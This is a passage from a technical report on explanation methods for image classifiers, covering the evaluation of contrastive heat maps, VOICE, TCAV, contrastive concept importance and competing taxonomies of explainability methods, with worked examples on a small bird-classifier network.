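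In 2022, AlRegib and Prabhushankar found no metric specific to contrastive or counterfactual explanations. Several tests now partly fill this gap, including Williamson and colleagues' class-sensitivity test, Eriksson and colleagues' blurring test, and the measures of validity and closeness for edited images.

Arrighi and colleagues measure what they call contrastivity. They draw one Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and one for another class chosen at random, then calculate the structural similarity of the two, where 1 means identical. They also use pixel flipping, which is much the same as deletion. On the 50-class ImageNet subset, the results were:

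| Training loss | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Similarity of two classes' maps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Triplet | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The network whose maps scored highest for faithfulness in pixel flipping had the least contrastive maps. Arrighi and colleagues caution that its maps may not be more faithful. The network may instead cope better with altered images, which would make the test more reliable. Low similarity between two maps also doesn't prove that they answer the contrastive question, because two random maps would differ too.

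To test a contrastive map more directly, we can record the difference between the two classes' logits during deletion, instead of the predicted class's probability. In the small network, the spoonbill's logit starts 2 above the flamingo's. Deleting cells in the order of the weighted contrast map removes this lead at the first step, giving an area of 0.25. In the CAM's order, the lead remains after the body is deleted and disappears only when the beak is deleted, giving an area of 0.75.

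### VOICE

A heat map gives no indication of how much it would change if the question changed slightly. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, use contrastive maps to estimate this. The name stands for "variance of induced contrastive explanations", and the method has three steps:

1. Run the network and find its prediction P.
2. For each class Q whose probability exceeds a threshold, draw a map for "Why P, rather than Q?", using the same loss as Contrast-CAM. For ImageNet, they set the threshold at 0.00001, below which the result no longer changed visibly.
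3. Calculate the variance of these maps at each pixel and scale the result. This is the uncertainty map.

The argument behind VOICE splits the variance of the network's output y into two parts:

V[y] = V[E(y|S)] + E[V(y|S)],

where S is the image masked by the explanation. According to Prabhushankar and AlRegib, masking tests deal only with the first part. The second comes from features that the explanation left out, and VOICE estimates it by comparing contrast classes.

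They summarize the uncertainty map in two numbers. One is its overlap with the explanation, calculated as the area that both mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks. The other is the map's mean divided by its standard deviation, which is high if the uncertainty is spread across the image. (They call this the signal-to-noise ratio, although here a high value is bad.)

They tested six networks and four explanation methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the average overlap was 0.39 when the prediction was correct and 0.52 when it was wrong. Overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and method. Both exceptions involved the Swin Transformer, and the one with Grad-CAM++ disappeared when they raised the threshold for counting a pixel as marked from 0.1 to 0.4. The second measure was higher for wrong predictions in all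 24 combinations.

These are differences between averages, so they don't show that VOICE can identify an individual mistake. The overlap also isn't comparable between explanation methods. Guided backpropagation had an overlap of 0.05 on AlexNet, compared with roughly 0.5 for the other three, because it marks so few pixels.

The word "uncertainty" also needs care. On the small network, the Contrast-CAM map for "spoonbill" is about [0, 7.0; 0, 0] against the flamingo and [12.0, 3.0; 4.0, 4.0] against the fox. The value at the body varies most, from 0 to 12, so the uncertainty map peaks there, as does the Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill". This large overlap would count against the explanation, even though the Grad-CAM map is exactly right about the logit. The value varies because the body separates a spoonbill from a fox but not from a flamingo. The variance also weights the fox and the flamingo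 equally, although the fox's probability is only 0.002.

VOICE is therefore better at showing which parts of an explanation depend on the contrast class than at deciding whether the explanation is faithful. It works only with gradient-based methods and needs one backward pass for each contrast class.

### A checklist for each group

For an indirect explanation:

- Ask people to predict the channel's response to new images, including images with moderate activations.
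- Add or remove the supposed feature in an image and measure the activation.
- Before using the channel to explain a prediction, set it to zero and see whether the class scores change.

For a direct explanation:

- Randomize the network's parameters and draw the map again. It should change.
- Run deletion and insertion with two different fills, and use the same output, logit or probability, as the heat map. Include a random ranking of the pixels for comparison.
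- If a test keeps only the marked region, compare maps that mark equal areas.
- If the map misses the object, cover the object and the marked region in turn. The scores will help to show whether the map or the network is at fault.

For a targeted explanation:

- Draw the map for a second class, preferably both a similar one and a very different one.
- Remove the marked region and record both classes' scores. For a contrastive question, the difference between them should shrink.
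- If the explanation is an edited image, run the classifier on that exact image, undo the changes one at a time, and try the edit on a retrained copy.
- In a study with people, include a group that sees no explanation, and measure what participants can do rather than which picture they prefer.

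## Methods that cross the groups, and other ways of grouping

A checklist for each group only helps if we know which group an explanation belongs to, and this is unclear for several well-known methods. AlRegib and Prabhushankar list CAM as direct and Grad-CAM as targeted, although the two can give nearly the same map. They call Grad-CAM targeted because it can produce a map for any class, even one that isn't in the image, but CAM can do this too, since it only needs the chosen class's weights from the final layer.

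Most of their direct methods also let the user choose which class to explain. LIME can fit its linear model to the probability of any class, RISE produced a separate map for "cow" in the photograph of sheep, and SmoothGrad can start from any logit. If being able to choose a class makes a method targeted, guided backpropagation has the best claim to stay in the direct group, and only because its maps hardly change with the class.

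Three of the targeted methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Causal-CAM) answer "Why P?", which AlRegib and Prabhushankar otherwise describe as a question for indirect and direct methods. There is some justification for calling Causal-CAM targeted, because it uses contrastive and counterfactual maps internally. Grad-CAM++ only changes Grad-CAM's weights, so it doesn't let the user ask a new question.

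AlRegib and Prabhushankar also link the groups to kinds of reasoning. Inductive reasoning applies associations learned from earlier examples, while abductive reasoning looks for a hypothesis that would support a conclusion. They treat indirect and direct explanations as inductive, and their three questions, including "Why P?", as abductive. In the course, however, Prabhushankar and AlRegib define an abductive explanation as one that justifies a decision already made. The conflict is sharper here because that definition covers every heat map in this report, direct or targeted.

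### TCAV

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, is harder to place than any of these. It measures whether a concept that people can name, such as "striped", raises the score of a class, such as "zebra". The calculation has four steps:

1. A user collects images that show the concept, and a set of random images for comparison.
2. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations of one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the concept.
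3. For each image of the class, the program computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that layer's activations, and takes the dot product with v. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the logit.
4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the result is positive.

Users normally repeat the procedure with different random images, because even a meaningless vector can produce a high score by chance.

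In the small network, we can apply TCAV to the three channel averages. Suppose the vector for "water" is (0, 0, 1) and the vector for "straight beak" is (0, 1, 0). The gradient of the spoonbill logit is (2, 2, 1), so the dot products are 1 for water and 2 for the beak. Both are positive, and both concepts get a score of 100% for "spoonbill". For "flamingo", water scores 100% and the beak 0%. The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so it doesn't show that the beak affects the spoonbill logit twice as strongly as water does. (Only a linear layer follows the averages, so the gradient is the same for every image and the scores are all or nothing. In earlier layers the gradient varies, and a score of 60%, for example, is possible.)

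AlRegib and Prabhushankar list TCAV as direct, although it marks no region of any image. The user chooses a class to ask about, which suggests a targeted explanation. TCAV also examines features inside the network across many images, which is closer to an indirect explanation. A reader can understand "stripes raise the zebra score" without knowing the network, but someone has to choose the layer and the example images. If the example images for "water" all contain wading birds, the concept vector will partly represent the birds.

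### Attributing a class difference to concepts

Recent methods learn the concepts from the network's activations, so nobody has to collect examples. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use such concepts to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" They take image crops of class P, record the activations in the penultimate layer, and approximate each set of activations as a sum of ten learned directions:

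a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u₁₀w₁₀.

Each direction w is a concept, and its coefficient u measures how strongly the concept is present. Neither can contain negative numbers. The method then applies integrated gradients to the difference between the two logits, M = y(P) − y(Q), with all coefficients at zero as the baseline. The contrastive importance of concept i is

CCIᵢ = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(αu)/∂uᵢ dα.

A positive value supports P over Q, and a negative value supports Q over P.

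Suppose the method finds two concepts in the small network, "wading bird" with the direction (1, 0, 1) for body and water, and "straight beak" with the direction (0, 1, 0). The spoonbill photograph has the channel averages (1, 0.5, 1), so the coefficients are 1 and 0.5. The contributions are:

| Concept | To the spoonbill logit | To the flamingo logit | To the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wading bird | 3 | 3 | 0 |
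| Straight beak | 1 | −1 | 2 |

"Wading bird" is the more important concept for "spoonbill", but it has no effect on the choice between the two birds. Visser and colleagues also split each value into these two parts, which distinguishes concepts that are irrelevant to both classes from concepts that support both equally.

They tested the method on a ResNet-50. For "beagle" and "English foxhound", which the network often confuses, several concepts raised both logits, so their effects largely cancelled out. One concept from the beagle's own set even favoured the foxhound. When they compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts favoured the beagle.

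They also removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary ranking, which considers only one class, was clearest for concepts that favoured Q. In another test, they measured whether removing concepts affected only the chosen pair or also a broader distinction, such as dogs against everything else. For the beagle and the foxhound, removing them affected both, so the concepts that best separated these breeds also carried evidence for "dog".

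The sum of ten directions only approximates the activations, and Visser and colleagues advise relying on the ranking and signs more than on the exact values. The concepts come only from images of P, so the list may lack a feature that only Q has. A concept that is absent from the photograph has a coefficient of zero and therefore no importance, so this method, like a heat map, can't reveal that an S-shaped neck is missing.

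The method addresses a targeted question, but its display is indirect. The user sees "concept 2" and a set of image crops, and has to work out what the crops have in common. CoCoX, an earlier method that Visser and colleagues describe, finds the smallest set of concepts to add or remove to change the prediction. It belongs with the counterfactual methods, but it returns a list of concepts instead of the edited photograph that those methods return.

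### Grouping uses instead of methods

Most of these conflicts disappear if the groups describe how someone uses an explanation rather than the formula behind it, as the 2023 definitions do. The child's Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill" is direct because she asks only about the network's answer. If the ornithologist asks the same program for a map of "flamingo", that map is targeted. CAM, LIME and RISE can also be used in both ways. Prabhushankar and AlRegib concede that many targeted methods can serve as direct ones. They also say that their ways of sorting explanations overlap, and that sorting is meant to make the requirements of an explanation easier to see.

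If we accept this defence, we can no longer tell a method's group from its name, or even from its heat map, so the heat map needs a caption that states the question and the class.

Some methods remain hard to classify. CASE chooses the contrast classes itself, so its user can ask "Why spoonbill?" without knowing that flamingos exist, which makes the explanation direct by the 2023 definition. But the calculation is contrastive, and a user who doesn't know this may wonder why the bird's body is less prominent in the map. A Grad-CAM map computed from the probability has the same problem. TCAV is also hard to classify, because its result concerns a whole class of images, while the definitions of direct and targeted explanations both refer to regions of a single image.

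### Are the three questions complete?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar base their claim that answering all three questions gives a complete explanation on a proof for a network with two classes, P and Q, whose probabilities add up to one. Let T(P) be the set of features on which the network bases the decision P, and T(Q) the set for Q. By the law of total probability and Bayes' theorem,

1 = p(T(P) | P) p(P) + p(not T(P) | P) p(P) + p(T(Q) | Q) p(Q) + p(not T(Q) | Q) p(Q).

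They treat the term containing T(P) as the correlation explanation, the term containing T(Q) as the contrastive explanation, and the two "not" terms as counterfactual explanations. They define an explanation as a function that maximizes such a probability, and conclude that the three kinds together maximize all the terms and therefore account for all the probability.

The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Given P, the probabilities of a feature set and its complement add to one. Suppose p(P) is 0.88 and p(T(P) | P) is 0.9. The two terms for P are then 0.792 and 0.088. If a better explanation raises the 0.9 to 1, the terms become 0.88 and 0. Their sum stays at 0.88, so one term can grow only if the other shrinks, and no set of explanations can maximize both.

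The equation would also hold if we replaced T(P) with any other event, such as "the photograph was taken on a Tuesday", so we can't use it to test whether a set of features explains anything.

The labels on the terms are also doubtful. The features that lead to Q answer "Why Q?", which is a correlation question about another class. Elsewhere, AlRegib and Prabhushankar define contrastive features as the features shared by P and Q. For the two birds in the small network, the shared features would be the body and the water, but their method, Contrast-CAM, marks the beak. In the course, they instead describe contrastive features as those that lead to P but not to Q, which fits Contrast-CAM much better.

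"Complete" also has other meanings in this field. For integrated gradients, it means the attributions add up to the change in the score. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations. A list of all the parameters and operations is perfectly complete by that standard, but nobody could read it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want methods to offer more detail at the expense of simplicity, and consider it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits the user can't understand.

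Suppose a viewer has a Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill", a blank Counterfactual-CAM map for the same class, and a contrastive map against "flamingo" that marks only the beak. These maps cover all three questions, but the viewer still couldn't predict what the network would do if someone painted an S-shaped neck into the image, because none of the maps shows one.

The three questions bring out different evidence, and each additional map takes about one backward pass to compute. It therefore makes sense to ask more than one question and use more than one contrast class when examining an important decision, without assuming that three maps explain it completely.

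### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues instead group explanations by the part of the network's work they describe. Explanations of processing show why a particular input led to a particular output, much like a trace of the steps a program ran. Explanations of representation describe the information the network contains, much like a description of a program's data structures. A separate category covers networks designed to explain themselves, which aren't post-hoc.

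In this scheme, LIME, occlusion, CAM and Grad-CAM all explain a network's processing. LIME uses a simpler model that approximates the network, and the others use a map of the image. Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of representation by whether they concern a whole layer, a single unit or a direction that combines several units. Feature visualizations fall under single units, and concept activation vectors under directions.

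This scheme groups CAM with Grad-CAM and separates TCAV from the heat maps. It also roughly matches the division between indirect explanations and the rest. But "Why spoonbill?" and "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" both concern processing, so the ornithologist can't use the scheme to decide which of two heat maps she needs. TCAV doesn't fit perfectly either, because its vector describes a representation but its score measures how that representation affects a class's logit.

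### Reference frame and granularity

Elisha and colleagues sort heat maps only by the question they are used to answer. Their first axis, the reference frame, separates pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second, granularity, separates questions about a class from questions about a group of classes, such as "Why dog?" AlRegib and Prabhushankar's scheme does not cover questions about groups.

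Elisha and colleagues classify Grad-CAM as pointwise, but they also show how to make it contrastive. Their general recipe keeps a method's calculation and changes the score that it explains:

- For "Why class A and not class B?", the method explains the difference between the two scores.
- For "Why this group?", it explains the sum of the scores in the group.
- For "Why class A and not the rest of its group?", it subtracts the sum of the other classes' scores from A's.

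In the small network, answering "Why a bird?" means adding the spoonbill and flamingo logits. Their CAMs add up to [16, 0; 4, 4], so the beak, which distinguishes the two birds, disappears from the explanation.

The rule for the rest of the group is less convincing. If the rest of the group is the flamingo and the fox, the map for "spoonbill" is [4, 8; 2, 2]. If the body weights of all three classes rose by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the body's value in the map would drop from 4 to 0. Subtracting the average of the other scores instead of their sum would avoid this.

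Elisha and colleagues also designed four metrics, one for each of these three questions and one for contrasts between two groups, such as cars and trucks. Each metric measures how the probabilities change as 10% to 90% of the most important pixels are blacked out in steps. In tests on four networks and three datasets, IIA (iterated integrated attributions), which averages gradients over several layers as well as the input, scored highest on all four. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the score for contrasts between two classes was 25.07 for IIA, 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped develop IIA. IIA came third on an existing contrastive metric, which Elisha and colleagues take as a sign that the metric is flawed.

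They conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because scores on the metric for "Why this group?" were much higher, at about 46 for IIA. But the metrics have different formulas, so their scores aren't comparable, and it is safer to compare methods on the same metric. The formula for "Why this group?" averages the drop in probability over the classes in the group. Each group has at least five classes, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average drop can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. If the scores are percentages, 46 is impossible, so the published figures must use some other scale or formula.

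### Why taxonomies disagree

Disagreements of this kind are common. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some group methods by how they work, others by what they produce, others along several independent dimensions, and the rest mix all of these. LIME appears in these papers as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a perturbation-based measure of feature importance. All three descriptions are accurate, because LIME perturbs the image, fits a simpler model and reports which regions matter.

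TCAV is a "concept model" in one paper and a "meta-explanation" in another. Speith would put it with the methods that measure the relevance of features, and note that the user defines the features. Another disagreement is harder to excuse, because two of the papers both distinguish perturbation from the use of gradients or network structure, but put integrated gradients on opposite sides of that line.

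Speith's main complaint is that authors often present categories as mutually exclusive when they aren't. Several papers list "visual", "local", "feature relevance" and "simplification" as separate categories, although LIME fits all four.

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, similarly found each of ten taxonomies redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Of the six methods that appeared in more than one taxonomy, four were classified in conflicting ways. He proposes a stricter scheme with two distinctions. A method is global if it fits new parameters to a sample of data, and otherwise local. It is backward if it sends gradients or similar quantities back through the network, and otherwise forward.

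The table places five methods in each scheme. Some of the entries are the researchers' own, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Method | AlRegib and Prabhushankar | Gilpin and colleagues | Elisha and colleagues | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Direct | Processing | Pointwise | Local, forward |
| Grad-CAM | Targeted | Processing | Pointwise | Local, backward |
| Contrast-CAM | Targeted | Processing | Contrastive | Local, backward |
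| LIME | Direct | Processing | Pointwise | Local, forward |
| TCAV | Direct | Representation | Not covered | Global, forward |

Even the strict scheme has hard cases. LIME fits the coefficients of a linear model to a sample of altered images, which seems to make it global by Søgaard's definition, but he classifies it as local. TCAV finds a concept vector using only forward passes but needs gradients to compute its score, so it should arguably count as backward.

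Søgaard also claims that no two methods from different categories can be equivalent. CAM and Grad-CAM seem to be a counterexample, at least on networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer. He also argues that local methods can't be unfaithful, because they only read off quantities from the network, which people may then misinterpret. In that sense, guided backpropagation is faithful to its own calculation, but this doesn't help a viewer who takes its map as the reason for a class score.

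Speith suggests a taxonomy that combines the existing dimensions and allows a method to have several labels. He doesn't think a single better taxonomy would solve the problem, so he also suggests a searchable database of methods and a decision tree of questions for choosing among them. He would let the same method appear at the end of several branches. Grad-CAM could then be listed both for the clinician who asks what led to the result and for someone who wants the evidence for a different diagnosis.
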